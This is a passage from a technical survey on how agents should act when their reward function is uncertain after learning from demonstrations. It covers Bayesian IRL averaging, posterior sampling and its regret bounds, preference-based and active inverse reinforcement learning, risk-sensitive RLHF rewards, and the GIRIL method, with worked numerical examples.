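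Averaging also requires the candidate rewards to share a scale. Suppose we triple the rewards in the case where B is the better action, so that A's reward is 3 and B's is 9. B is still better in that case, but the mean reward of A is now 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6 and that of B is 0.3 × 9 − 0.7 × 1 = 2, so the agent switches to B. An optimal demonstrator's behaviour reveals nothing about the scale, so the scale depends entirely on the prior. Potential shaping doesn't cause this problem, because the average of several shaped rewards is the average reward with the average shaping.

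Lazzati and Metelli show that a prior that looks neutral can favour some behaviours: if each reward is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, some policies are more likely than others to be optimal. They propose priors that treat all policies alike, and derive the resulting average reward. For an optimal demonstrator, this average is 1 for each demonstrated action, 0 for the other actions in the same states, and one divided by the number of actions in every state the demonstrator didn't visit. In their simulations, an agent that planned with this reward in a changed gridworld tried to replay the demonstrated actions. Without outside knowledge about goals, planning with the average reward is therefore close to imitation.

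### When the average contradicts the demonstrations

Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that planning with the posterior mean can lead to actions the demonstrator never took, even in states where the demonstrator acted. Their example is a chain of five states. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the leftmost state. The true reward is 0.1 in the leftmost state, 1 in the rightmost and 0 in between, so the demonstrator always tries to move right. The learner knows the three zeros and has to infer the other two rewards. Although the priors peak at the true values, an agent that plans with the posterior mean stays in the leftmost state. With a uniform prior, it also turns back from the second state. The most probable reward, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, gives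 the right policy in both cases.

Much of this comes from Choi and Kim's assumption that every reward lies between 0 and 1, which cuts off large parts of their wide normal priors. As a result, the average reward before any demonstration is about 0.47 for the leftmost state and 0.54 for the rightmost, and staying put looks attractive. The Boltzmann likelihood then keeps some weight on rewards under which the demonstrator made mistakes.

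If the demonstrator is certain to be optimal, this problem does not arise. Choi and Kim explain that the rewards that make a policy optimal are those that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. Any average of such rewards satisfies them too. On the grid, every accepted value for C3 is at most about 12.3, so the average is as well. Lazzati and Metelli prove a similar result for their averages when the demonstrator is fallible. In the original environment, the best policy for the average reward is also best for the true reward if the learner has the right model of the demonstrator and knows the demonstrator's whole policy, which a few demonstrations don't reveal.

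With a fallible demonstrator and little data, an agent that contradicts the demonstrations may be correcting a probable mistake, which raises the expected return if the posterior is right. In Choi and Kim's gridworld tests with the correct prior, however, the MAP estimate lost less than the posterior mean in all four comparisons. Where the gap was largest, the MAP estimate lost 0.16 and the mean lost 2.21. With a uniform prior, the MAP estimate did better in three of the four. These results don't refute the linearity argument, because the demonstrators were optimal and the likelihood assumed they were not. The mean was also estimated by sampling, which adds error. The MAP estimate, for its part, ignores how large the less probable payoffs are. If B paid 10 with probability 0.3, its average would be 2.3 and an agent acting once should take it. But the most probable payoff would still be −1,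 so an agent using the MAP estimate would take A.

For some kinds of reward, the mean is hard to write down. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) infer rewards that depend on earlier events, such as a reward for reaching the office only after picking up coffee. They represent each reward as a small machine with a few memory states, and use the most probable machine because they consider it unclear what averaging machines would mean. One can define an average by running all the machines side by side and averaging their rewards, but ten machines with three states each could require 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, combined states.

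### When more evidence will arrive

Now suppose the agent acts for ten episodes and sees the reward after each one. If it tries B first, it learns B's reward immediately. With probability 0.3, B gives 3, and the agent continues with B for a total of 30. Otherwise B gives −1, and the agent switches to A for the remaining nine episodes, for a total of 8. The expected total is 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 8 = 14.6, compared with 10 for always taking A.

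This plan breaks the second premise, because how often the agent takes B now depends on B's reward. On average it takes B 3.7 times and A 6.3 times. If these numbers did not depend on B's reward, it would earn 3.7 × 0.2 + 6.3 × 1 = 7.04 on average. It earns twice as much because nearly all its choices of B happen when B is good.

To get this benefit, the agent has to plan for what it could learn as well as update its beliefs. An agent that always takes the action with the highest current mean would start with A, learn nothing about B, and never change its beliefs or behaviour. Trying B lowers the expected reward in the first episode by 0.8, but the gain from what the agent learns grows with the number of episodes left. With two episodes, trying B first yields an expected total of 1.8, compared with 2 for always taking A. With three, it yields 3.4, compared with 3.

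Thompson sampling is a simpler way to explore. In each episode the agent draws one of the two payoffs for B according to its current beliefs and acts as if the draw were true. It therefore tries B with probability 0.3 in each episode until it has tried it once, after which it knows which action is better. The delay lowers its expected total reward compared with trying B immediately.

| Expected total over ten episodes | Payoffs observed | Payoffs never observed |
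|---|---|---|
| Always take A | 10 | 10 |
| Try B once, then keep the better action | 14.6 | not possible |
| Thompson sampling | 13.3 | 7.6 |

The last column shows pure imitation learning. The agent's beliefs stay the same, so Thompson sampling keeps choosing B 30% of the time and earns 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76 per episode. The same distribution and rule that earned 3.3 more than always taking A now earn 2.4 less. So a distribution over rewards gives an agent reason to explore only if exploring produces evidence about the reward.

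*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* considers agents that don't perceive the reward directly. Replacing the unseen reward with its expected value preserves the expected return of every policy, but it hides how much the agent loses by not knowing the true reward. Regret, the usual measure of this loss, is the gap between the agent's return and that of an agent that knew the truth from the beginning. In the example, an agent that knew the truth would get an expected return of 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 = 16, so always taking A has an expected regret of 6. After the replacement, B gives a reward of 0.2 for certain, and the regret appears to be zero.

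That post also describes a case where regret is unavoidable, because two states give different rewards but look the same whatever the agent does. In other cases the agent can find out which state it is in by an experiment that has a drawback. In the post's example, an agent pulls levers to shape scrap metal inside a closed box, and opening the shutter to look inside ruins the shape. Such an agent should check its work now and then, and rely on what it has learned the rest of the time.

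The agent can also get information by asking the demonstrator. A truthful answer before the first episode would raise the expected total reward from 14.6 to 16, so the agent should be willing to sacrifice up to 1.4 units of reward for it. If the agent can't test B itself, that limit rises to 6.

Demonstrations are a poor guide to gathering information. A demonstrator who already knows B's reward has no reason to test it, so the agent has no tests to copy. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) addresses a related problem, in which the demonstrator sees the full state of the environment and the agent doesn't. Its method infers a reward posterior from the demonstrations, then learns a policy that accounts for the value of information. The demonstrations can't show the penalty for exploration that the demonstrator never does, so the designer has to specify it in the prior.

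### When the agent cares about risk

The first premise fails if the agent treats an uncertain payoff as better or worse than its average. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive one formula that covers both attitudes. They work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model against a reward learned from people's comparisons of its outputs. A penalty keeps the trained model close to a reference model. Its size is a weight β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Their effective reward, a single number that stands in for the uncertain reward r of an output, is:

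r̃ = ±β log E[ exp(±r/β) ]

The signs are both plus or both minus. With plus, uncertainty raises the effective reward above the mean, which is optimism. With minus it lowers it, which is pessimism. For β = 1, the two values for B are:

- Optimistic: log(0.3e³ + 0.7e⁻¹) ≈ 1.84
- Pessimistic: −log(0.3e⁻³ + 0.7e) ≈ −0.65

A always gives a reward of 1, so its effective reward is 1 for both the optimist and the pessimist. The optimist prefers B, but only if β is below about 2.4, and the pessimist prefers A by a wider margin than before. As β grows, B's optimistic and pessimistic values both approach its mean of 0.2. As β shrinks towards zero, the optimistic value approaches 3 and the pessimistic value approaches −1.

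The optimistic form comes from treating the choice of an output as an inference problem. Hahami and colleagues imagine an event called optimality, which happens with probability exp(r/β) after shifting all rewards so that the highest possible one is zero. In the example, this means subtracting 3. The probability of optimality is then e⁻², about 0.14, for A. For B it is 1 if B is good and e⁻⁴ if B is bad, which averages to about 0.31. Conditioning on optimality therefore favours B.

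Hahami and colleagues call this the Bayesian-optimal use of an uncertain reward under that assumption about success. The result depends heavily on the assumption, which makes the agent average exponentials of the reward, so a payoff of 3 counts about 55 times as much as a payoff of −1. The original RLHF objective averages the reward itself. Its KL penalty doesn't depend on the reward, so the linearity argument still applies and the mean reward is still the right one to use.

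To derive the pessimistic form, Hahami and colleagues introduce an adversary who may replace the agent's beliefs with worse ones, subject to a penalty of β times the KL divergence between the two. The adversary's best choice is to multiply the probability of each reward r by exp(−r/β) and rescale. For B, this cuts the probability of the good payoff from 0.3 to about 0.008. The average payoff under the new beliefs is −0.97, and adding the penalty of 0.32 gives −0.65. A smaller β lowers the penalty for a given change in beliefs and makes the agent more cautious.

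If the reward has a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula simplifies to:

r̃ = μ ± σ²/(2β)

The payoff of B has a variance of 3.36, so this version gives 1.88 and −1.48. The first number is close to the exact 1.84, but the second is below −1, B's lowest possible payoff. Hahami and colleagues warn that the Gaussian version can be this pessimistic when β is small, but they recommend it for ensembles of three to ten models, which are too small to show the shape of the distribution. Several common rules for combining the members of an ensemble are special cases or approximations of the pessimistic form.

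They use one β for both the KL penalty and the attitude to uncertainty for simplicity, but note that the two could differ. The best policy gives each output a probability proportional to the reference model's probability times exp(r̃/β). If the reference model chooses A and B equally often and β is 1, the trained model chooses B 31% of the time with the mean reward, 70% with the optimistic reward and 16% with the pessimistic one. The 31% results from the penalty for leaving the reference model, not from uncertainty about B.

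Optimism can make an agent explore when it will see the results, but it differs from valuing information because the agent would be optimistic even if it never saw them. The formula depends only on the payoff distribution, so B still gets 1.84 if a fresh coin toss decides its payoff every time and there is nothing to learn. An optimistic agent also chooses B when it acts only once, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.8.

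Applying the formula to each step of a longer task can also misjudge the risk. If the agent takes B ten times, the total is either 30 or −10, because the same unknown reward function applies throughout and B's payoff is the same every time. Applying the formula to this total gives −9.6. Adding up the pessimistic values for each step gives −6.5, because this treats the uncertainty as if it partly cancelled out across steps.

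### When several actions are judged together

The third premise fails when the agent proposes several actions and only the best one counts. A language model that offers a user several answers is in this position. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, propose an objective for such cases, which they call ROSA, for Randomized Objectives, Set Actions. In its main version, the policy π draws n actions Y₁ to Yₙ independently, a reward function R comes from a distribution ρ, and the score is the highest reward among the actions:

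J(π) = E[ max over i of R(Yᵢ) ]

The same R judges all n actions. Suppose that n is 2 and the policy chooses B with probability p. Two As score 1, two Bs score 0.2 on average, and one of each scores 3 if B is good and 1 if it isn't, for an average of 1.6. The expected score is

J = (1 − p)² × 1 + 2p(1 − p) × 1.6 + p² × 0.2 = 1 + 1.2p − 2p²,

which is highest at p = 0.3, where it is 1.18. Always taking A scores 1. An agent that could coordinate its two draws would always propose one A and one B and score 1.6, but ROSA draws them independently, so they often coincide.

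Training credits each action only with the amount it adds to the maximum. If both draws are the same action, neither gets any credit, since one alone would have scored the same. If one draw is A and the other is B, B adds 2 when B is good, for an average credit of 0.6, and A adds 2 when B is bad, for an average credit of 1.4. At p = 0.3, the other draw is A 70% of the time and B 30%. The expected credit is then 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 for B and 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.42 for A, so neither action is worth choosing more often.

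GX-Chen and colleagues prove a general form of this balance for m candidate reward functions, each of which gives 1 to its own best action and 0 to every other. If candidate i has probability αᵢ and the policy takes its best action with probability pᵢ, the expected score, which is the maximum over n draws, is the sum of αᵢ[1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]. When n is at least 2, each increase in pᵢ adds less than the one before, because another draw is more likely to have covered candidate i already. If the candidates are also equally probable, the only optimal policy therefore takes each best action with probability 1/m. The same policy is optimal for any other score that increases with the number of successful actions, as long as each additional success adds less than the one before.

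The optimal policy's action probabilities don't generally match the probabilities of the candidates. They do match with two candidates and two draws, which is why B gets exactly 0.3 above. With three draws, the probability of B rises to 0.40, and with ten to 0.48. The optimal policy may also never take an unlikely candidate's best action. If three candidates have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and there are two draws, it takes their best actions with probabilities of 2/3, 1/3 and 0. With enough draws, it would also take the third candidate's best action, but a large n can make training slow because the objective is flatter around its optimum. With two equally probable candidates, the curvature there is about six times smaller for ten draws than for two.

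Both the set of actions and the distribution over rewards are needed for the behaviour to differ. If B always gave a reward of 0.2, "always A" would still be the best policy with more draws. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) finds the same for continuous actions with a fixed reward. Judging a policy by the best of several tries can make it more varied for a while during training, but the optimum is still a single action.

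Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, study ReMax, an objective that is the same as ROSA's when there is only one state. In one of their examples, how much the policy spreads its choices across actions depends on the size of the possible reward. One action always gives a reward of 2. The other gives either 0 or some positive reward, with a mean of 1. With two draws, the optimal policy never takes the uncertain action if its highest possible reward is at most 2. The policy takes it 25% of the time if that reward is 4, and 31% of the time if it is 10. A bonus for random behaviour, the usual way to keep a policy varied, would give the uncertain action the same probability in all three cases because its mean reward is the same.

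GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a small model trained on two opposed reward functions. One rewards number sequences with the same parity as the last number in the prompt, and the other rewards the opposite. The average reward is zero for every sequence, so the model learned nothing from ordinary training, while ROSA trained it to produce both kinds. In a larger test with mathematics problems, each of four reward functions required a correct answer in a different length range. Ordinary training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters. ROSA produced answers in all four ranges and solved as many problems as ordinary training.

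They say this diversity comes without any loss of expected reward. That is true when the candidates are equally probable, because each best action then has the same mean, but it is not true for A and B. A single draw from the policy with p = 0.3 earns 0.76 on average, the same as Thompson sampling without feedback and less than the 1 that A earns on average. The maximum is a sensible score only if someone can recognise the best action after seeing the options. A user choosing between answers may be able to, but a robot that learned from one recording and never sees a reward cannot.

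ReMax can also guide exploration when the agent can see its rewards. Nishimori and colleagues tested it on problems with ten actions and 1,000 rounds, drawing candidate rewards from a posterior that they updated after every round. ReMax's regret was similar to that of Thompson sampling. For larger tasks, they used a version without an explicit posterior, which treats the changing Q-value estimates during training as if they were posterior draws. This version explored well in simple video games without a bonus for random behaviour. But those agents received the true reward throughout, and the variation in their estimates came from training, not from uncertainty about what a demonstrator wanted.

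## Exploring by sampling a reward function and acting on it

In a task with many steps, posterior sampling draws one complete hypothesis and acts on it for a whole episode. Strens (2000), in *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the method, which later work calls PSRL, for posterior sampling for reinforcement learning. It repeats five steps:

1. Draw one reward function from the current posterior. If the agent doesn't know how the environment responds to its actions, draw the transition probabilities too.
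2. Compute the optimal policy for this draw.
3. Follow that policy for a whole episode without drawing again.
4. Record the rewards, or whatever other feedback arrives.
5. Update the posterior by Bayes' rule and return to step 1.

The agent thus follows each policy with the probability that it is optimal, given what the agent knows. As the posterior narrows, the draws become more alike, so the agent explores less without needing a schedule. Strens considers it intractable to find the optimal way to explore, because that would require averaging over every future course of action. PSRL, by contrast, solves only one ordinary planning problem per episode.

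### Why the agent keeps its draw

An agent stands in the middle of a corridor, 10 steps from each end. A goal is equally likely to be at the left end or the right end. An agent that draws "left" and keeps to it reaches the left end in 10 steps. If the goal isn't there, the agent walks 20 steps to the other end. On average, it finds the goal after 20 steps.

An agent that redraws at every step learns nothing until it reaches an end, so each new draw is equally likely to be left or right. Its path to the first end is a random walk that takes 10² = 100 steps on average, and it finds the goal after an average of 110. Doubling the length of the corridor doubles the time to the first end for the agent that keeps its draw and quadruples it for the agent that redraws.

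Strens argued for keeping one hypothesis for several steps, instead of redrawing as often as possible as an earlier method did. For tasks without natural episodes, he suggested drawing a new hypothesis every N steps, with N related to how far ahead the agent needs to plan.

A drawback of keeping the draw is that a posterior sampler learns only from what it happens to see while pursuing a goal. Suppose a sign one step off the corridor shows where the goal is. Reading it takes two steps, there and back, and would cut the average from 20 steps to 12. The sampler never reads it, because each draw gives the goal a definite location, so the detour would only add steps.

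### What the guarantees assume

The theory measures Bayesian regret, which is the agent's regret averaged over all the environments that the prior considers possible. Most proofs start from the same observation. Before each episode, given everything the agent has seen, the true environment and the drawn environment have the same probability distribution. On average, the best return in the drawn environment therefore equals the best return in the true one, which gives:

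expected regret = E[ return of the policy in the drawn environment − its return in the true environment ]

So the agent loses reward only to the extent that its sampled reward functions overestimate what it will get, and acting on a sample takes it to the places where the estimate was wrong. In the corridor, suppose the goal is worth 1 and an episode is just long enough to reach one end. Under the first sample, the agent expects a reward of 1 but gets 0.5 on average, so the regret is 0.5. After that, it knows where the goal is and has no further regret.

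Osband, Russo and Van Roy (2013) proved in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* that regret grows at most in proportion to HS√(AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps per episode, K the number of episodes and T = HK the total number of steps. Because this bound grows with the square root of T, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as T increases. This was one of the first such results for a method not based on optimism.

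An optimistic algorithm plans for the most favourable environment that is still plausible. In *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (2017), Osband and Van Roy show that if an optimistic algorithm has a regret bound with the usual kind of proof, the Bayesian regret of PSRL is at most about twice that bound. They also explain why PSRL often does much better in practice. Suppose an episode leads to one of 100 states at random, and the agent's estimate of each state's reward has an independent error of about 0.1. The errors mostly cancel, so the average reward is uncertain by only 0.01. An optimistic algorithm that raises all 100 rewards by 0.1 overestimates the average by 0.1, ten times that uncertainty. A posterior draw raises some rewards and lowers others, so its average is typically off by only 0.01. When Osband and Van Roy simulated 1,000 episodes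 in a similar environment, the optimistic estimates became far too high as the number of states grew, even when the algorithm knew all the transition probabilities, while the sampled estimates stayed stable.

Their own bound, H√(SAT), requires the agent's beliefs about different parts of the environment to be independent. A posterior learned from demonstrations violates this, because demonstrations make beliefs about the rewards of different states correlated. In *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, Goo and Hong (2026) proved that unmodified PSRL has a regret of order √(SAH³K) for any prior, including correlated ones. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on this rate for the worst prior by more than logarithmic factors. An agent can therefore use the posterior it learned from demonstrations as its prior for exploring.

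The bound is of little use for short runs. For a nine-cell grid with four actions and ten-step episodes, the leading term is about 190√K, ignoring constants and logarithms. With rewards between 0 and 1, an agent can lose at most 10 per episode, so the bound is informative only after about 360 episodes at the earliest. Actual losses can be far smaller, as in the corridor.

All these results assume that the true environment is a draw from the prior. If the goal is up a staircase and the prior gives that location no probability, the agent will never look there. When the prior comes from demonstrations, a wrong model of the demonstrator can have the same effect by giving the true reward almost no probability. Goo and Hong also assume that the agent can sample exactly from the posterior and plan exactly, which is possible only for small problems, and that it observes a reward at every step. The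 last assumption fails for an agent that has only demonstrations.

### When no feedback arrives

In the corridor, an agent that can't tell whether it has reached the goal keeps losing 0.5 per episode, just as Thompson sampling in the previous section kept choosing action B without feedback on the payoffs.

On the nine-cell grid, sampling may not even vary the agent's behavior. If the learner assumes an optimal demonstrator, every draw sends an agent in A1 to C1, as in the demonstration. If it instead assumes a fallible demonstrator, with κ = 1, and a uniform prior for C3 between −20 and 20, about one draw in 40 makes C3 worth walking to. The average reward for C3 is still about −3.7, so each of these trips has an expected return of −2.7 instead of 9. Unless the agent can see the reward in C3, it learns nothing from the trip and will make it again in another 40 episodes or so.

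Evidence about the reward then has to come from another source. People can compare the agent's attempts or give more demonstrations. The agent can also learn more from the existing demonstrations by finding out how its environment works.

### Comparisons in place of rewards

Many people find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to score each one. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) adapts PSRL to this kind of feedback. In each round, its algorithm, DPS, independently samples two sets of rewards and transition probabilities from the posterior. It plans for each sample, carries out both plans, and asks the user which trajectory was better.

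The answer is a single bit about two whole trajectories, and DPS has to work out which states and actions were responsible. It describes each trajectory by a vector x that counts the visits to every pair of state and action. It assumes that the trajectory's value to the user is r·x, the sum of the unknown rewards r over those visits. In the version that Novoseller and colleagues analyse, the user prefers the second trajectory with probability ½ + r·d, where d = x₂ − x₁ is the difference in visits. Let y be ½ if the user prefers the second trajectory and −½ otherwise. Then y is a noisy measurement of r·d, and Bayesian linear regression can estimate the rewards:

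M = λI + Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ

r̂ = M⁻¹ Σ yᵢdᵢ

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is the strength of a prior centred on zero. DPS draws rewards from a normal distribution with mean r̂ and covariance M⁻¹, widened by a factor needed for the regret proof.

In the corridor, suppose that only the rewards at the two ends are unknown, that both start with mean 0 and variance 1, and that λ is 1. The agent tries both ends, and the user prefers the right one, so d is −1 for the left end and +1 for the right. The estimates become −1/6 and +1/6. The variance of the difference between the two rewards falls from 2 to 2/3, but the variance of their sum remains 2, because comparing the ends gives no information about the overall level of reward. Without the extra widening, a new draw favours the right end 66% of the time. In 55% of the following rounds, both draws will favour the same end, so the user will have nothing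 to compare and the agent will learn nothing.

The regret analysis counts the losses of both trajectories. It compares the squared regret in each round with the information gained about which policy is optimal, and shows that this ratio is eventually at most SA/2. There are no more than A^(SH) deterministic policies, so the agent can gain at most SH log A of such information in total. Over N rounds, with T = HN, the regret of one of the two policies is then at most

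√( SA/2 × SH log A × N ) = S√( AT log A / 2 ).

The rate for both together is S√(2AT log A). According to Novoseller and colleagues, this was the first regret guarantee for reinforcement learning from preferences. It holds with high probability and only in the limit of many rounds, because the proof relies on the estimated transition probabilities having converged. The rate lacks the factor H found in the 2013 bound for PSRL, but this doesn't mean comparisons are more informative than rewards, because the linear preference model only makes sense if the values of two trajectories differ by at most ½, so the rewards must be small when episodes are long.

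Novoseller and colleagues tested DPS in three simulated environments, with 100 runs for each setting:

- RiverSwim has six states and two actions. A small reward is easy to find, and a larger one requires choosing the other action persistently.
- The second environment consisted of random decision problems with ten states and five actions.
- In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, in episodes of up to 500 steps.

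In the experiments, a program rather than real users compared the total rewards of the two trajectories, with five levels of noise. DPS clearly outperformed an earlier preference-based method that explores by sometimes acting at random, and it was competitive with PSRL, which received the true reward at every step. In RiverSwim, most versions of DPS did best with a little noise in the comparisons. When the comparisons were almost noiseless, the agent had more trouble leaving the small reward. The experiments support the algorithm more than the theorem, since the best results often came from reward models that lack a complete regret proof.

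DPS starts with no information about the rewards. An agent with demonstrations could instead start from the posterior inferred from them, so the user wouldn't have to make comparisons whose answers are already clear from the demonstrations. Novoseller and colleagues didn't try this.

### Asking for more demonstrations

In active IRL, the agent chooses where the next demonstration should start. On the nine-cell grid, a second demonstration from A1 would probably repeat the first. One from C2 would be much more useful, because the best move there depends on the reward in C3. Posterior sampling can't make this choice because it treats a single drawn reward as the true one, which leaves nothing to learn from a demonstration. It ignores the sign in the corridor for the same reason. Active IRL therefore needs a rule that scores possible starting points using the whole posterior.

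Asking for demonstrations wherever the demonstrator's next action is hardest to predict can fail badly. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) show this in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using a grid with a "jail" cell that nobody can leave. All actions there are equally good, so the demonstrator picks one at random and remains unpredictable however often the agent watches. An agent using a rule that Kweon and colleagues proposed in 2023, which adds up this unpredictability along a trajectory, asked for demonstrations from the jail every time and learned nothing useful.

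ActiveVaR, which Brown, Cui and Niekum (2018) introduced in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, finds the states from which the agent's current plan could go most wrong. The agent plans with the most probable reward function, then samples many others from the posterior and computes how much the plan would lose under each, starting from each state. A state's score is its value at risk, for example the 95th percentile of these losses. If the plan loses nothing under 90 of 100 samples and 5 under the other ten, the score is 5, although the average loss is 0.5. The agent asks about the state with the highest score, and stops asking once every score is below a chosen threshold.

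On 8-by-8 grids, Brown and colleagues found that ActiveVaR reduced losses faster than random questions. They also tried a version in which a person marks the good and bad parts of the agent's own attempt. ActiveVaR took 0.01 seconds to choose a question, while an earlier method based on information gain took 866 seconds but learned more from each question. One weakness of ActiveVaR is that the loss from a starting state may result from a decision much later on the path, where a question would be more informative.

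Bajgar and colleagues propose a rule called PAC-EIG. The first part stands for "probably approximately correct": the agent wants a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. The second part stands for expected information gain. The rule works as follows:

1. Draw many sets of Q-values from the posterior.
2. For each set, compare the agent's planned action in every state with each alternative. Label it correct if it is at least as good, approximately correct if it is worse by less than ε(1 − γ), and incorrect otherwise.
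3. For each possible starting state, simulate demonstrations and estimate how much they would reveal about these labels.
4. Ask for a demonstration from the state where this number is highest.

A companion rule, Reward-EIG, measures information about the rewards themselves. If the agent already knows to avoid C3, learning whether the penalty for entering it is 1 or 12 still counts as information gain under Reward-EIG, but not under PAC-EIG.

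As long as no policy meets the PAC standard, there is always a state where one more observed action has an expected information gain of at least

δ(1 − exp(−κ(1 − γ)ε))² / (4A²(A − 1)³S).

The initial uncertainty about the labels is at most log 3 × SA(A − 1), so dividing this by the minimum gain gives an upper bound on the expected number of questions. This was the first such guarantee for active IRL with a fallible demonstrator, but it is extremely loose. For a 10-by-10 grid with four actions, κ = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is about 1.5 trillion questions.

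In the experiments, a few dozen questions were enough. On 10-by-10 grids with two possible starting cells, a version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to the states the agent expects to visit met the 0.1 standard within 50 questions, and its true regret was zero. The unweighted version did about as well as ActiveVaR and Reward-EIG, so the improvement came from the weighting. On 8-by-8 grids where an episode could start anywhere, ActiveVaR roughly matched both of the new rules. On the grid with the jail, PAC-EIG and Reward-EIG led to an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs. These results are a best case because the simulated demonstrators followed the Boltzmann model with a κ that the agent knew.

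How well the scoring rules work depends on the posterior they use. Bajgar and colleagues tested this with QVIRL, their approximate method for larger problems. On random grids, the agent used Reward-EIG to request up to 30 demonstrations of five steps each. It learned almost as well with QVIRL's posterior as with samples from the exact posterior, but it stopped improving after ten requests with AVRIL's posterior, which is far too narrow.

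Another QVIRL experiment used Lunar Lander, the task of landing a simulated spacecraft. The agent began with one full demonstration and then requested segments of ten steps. Averaged over ten runs, both Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR did substantially better than random requests. But the agent chose from 100 candidate states that an expert had visited, so the test shows that the posterior can rank familiar situations by how informative they are, but not whether it can identify unfamiliar ones worth asking about.

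### Exploring to learn how the environment works

Active IRL usually assumes that the agent knows the environment and can request a demonstration from any state. In *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lindner, Krause and Ramponi drop both assumptions. Their agent must visit a state to learn what its actions do there, and an expert recommends an action in each state it visits.

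What a recommendation implies about the reward depends on the environment. In one of their examples, an expert recommends the path to a carrot over the path to a treasure. The expert may prefer the treasure but consider it too hard to reach. Suppose the carrot is worth 1 and is certain to be reached, while the treasure path succeeds with probability p. The recommendation then implies that the treasure is worth at most 1/p. This limit is 10 if the agent discovers that the path succeeds 10% of the time, and about 1.1 if it succeeds 90% of the time. The agent can therefore narrow the set of possible rewards by exploring the path, even if it never sees a reward.

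Their algorithm, AceIRL, works with the set of all rewards that fit the recommendations and doesn't use a prior. For every state and action, it computes a limit on how wrong the reward could be, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of visits. The simple version plans as if this uncertainty were the reward to maximize, which leads it to places it has rarely visited. The full version predicts how much each exploration policy would reduce the uncertainty, and ignores uncertainty that affects only policies that can't be optimal. In the worst case, both need on the order of H⁵R²SA/ε² samples, where R is the largest possible reward and ε is the permitted error. This is the same order as for a learner that can sample any state at will.

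Lindner and colleagues counted the samples each method needed to bring its regret below 0.4, where 0 is the best policy and 1 the worst. They averaged the counts over 50 runs and updated the exploration policy every 50 episodes.

| Method | Four Paths | Double Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Full AceIRL | 10,780 | 11,580 |
| Simple AceIRL | 24,180 | 16,240 |
| Random exploration | 17,840 | 23,640 |
| TRAVEL, which can sample any state at will | 1,560 | 1,120 |

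Heading for the greatest uncertainty was worse than random exploration in Four Paths, an environment based on the treasure example. The full version did best among the methods that had to walk, but it needed seven to ten times as many samples as TRAVEL. Its advantage depends on frequent updates. With 200 episodes between updates, it needed 16,160 samples in Four Paths, not far below random exploration. On a small gridworld, it needed 48 samples, compared with 45 for random exploration.

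The agent received a new recommendation in every state it reached, so these numbers don't separate the benefit of knowing the environment from the benefit of more advice. If the advice stopped after the first recommendation, walking the treasure path would still give the agent an upper limit on the treasure's value but no lower limit, because a worthless treasure would also fit the recommendation.

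## A generated family of rewards learned from one short demonstration

GIRIL, the method of Yu and colleagues, gives its agent one short recording of a demonstration and no recommendations, comparisons or rewards. The agent then practises alone. From the recording, GIRIL learns a latent reward family r(s, a, z), where z is a random input. Yu and colleagues credit the method's success to the "sampling-based self-supervised exploration" that this family enables. Their agents outperformed the demonstrator in six Atari games, but the rewards used to train those agents did not depend on z, and much of the success may have little to do with the demonstrator's goal.

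### How GIRIL turns prediction errors into rewards

GIRIL trains a conditional variational autoencoder on the demonstration. This consists of two main neural networks, an encoder and a decoder, linked by the random vector z. The encoder takes two consecutive states, s and s′, and outputs a normal distribution over z. The decoder takes s and z and tries to reconstruct s′. In the Atari games, a state is a stack of four screen images, and z has one number for each possible action. Training maximises:

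E[ log p(s′ | z, s) ] − KL( q(z | s, s′) ‖ p(z | s) ) − α · KL( q(â | s, s′) ‖ π(a | s) )

- The first term grows as the decoder predicts the next state more accurately.
- The second term keeps the encoder's distribution q over z close to a prior, which a third network computes from s alone.
- The third term makes z identify the demonstrator's action. The softmax function turns z into a list of positive numbers â that add up to one, and the term penalises any difference between â and the demonstrator's policy π. Its weight α is 100 for Atari.

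None of these terms depends on whether an action was a good choice. The demonstration is a sample of how the game responds to actions, and random play could supply the same kind of sample.

After training, GIRIL freezes the model and computes a reward for every step the agent takes:

1. Feed the agent's state s and next state s′ into the encoder, and draw a z.
2. Blend the agent's real action a with the action that z encodes: ã = w·a + (1 − w)·softmax(z). Here a is a list with a 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others.
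3. Let the decoder predict the next state ŝ′ from s and ã.
4. Pay the agent the squared prediction error, ‖ŝ′ − s′‖².

The reward is therefore high wherever a model trained on the demonstration predicts badly. In the nine-cell grid, suppose the model predicts the two demonstrated moves perfectly and makes an error of 1 on every other move. Walking to C1 like the demonstrator earns a return of 0, the lowest possible, while moving forever without making either demonstrated move earns 10. A demonstrator with this reward function and κ = 1 would produce the recording about once in 600,000 attempts, compared with once in 16 if the reward were zero everywhere. Bayesian IRL would therefore assign almost no probability to the reward that GIRIL learns.

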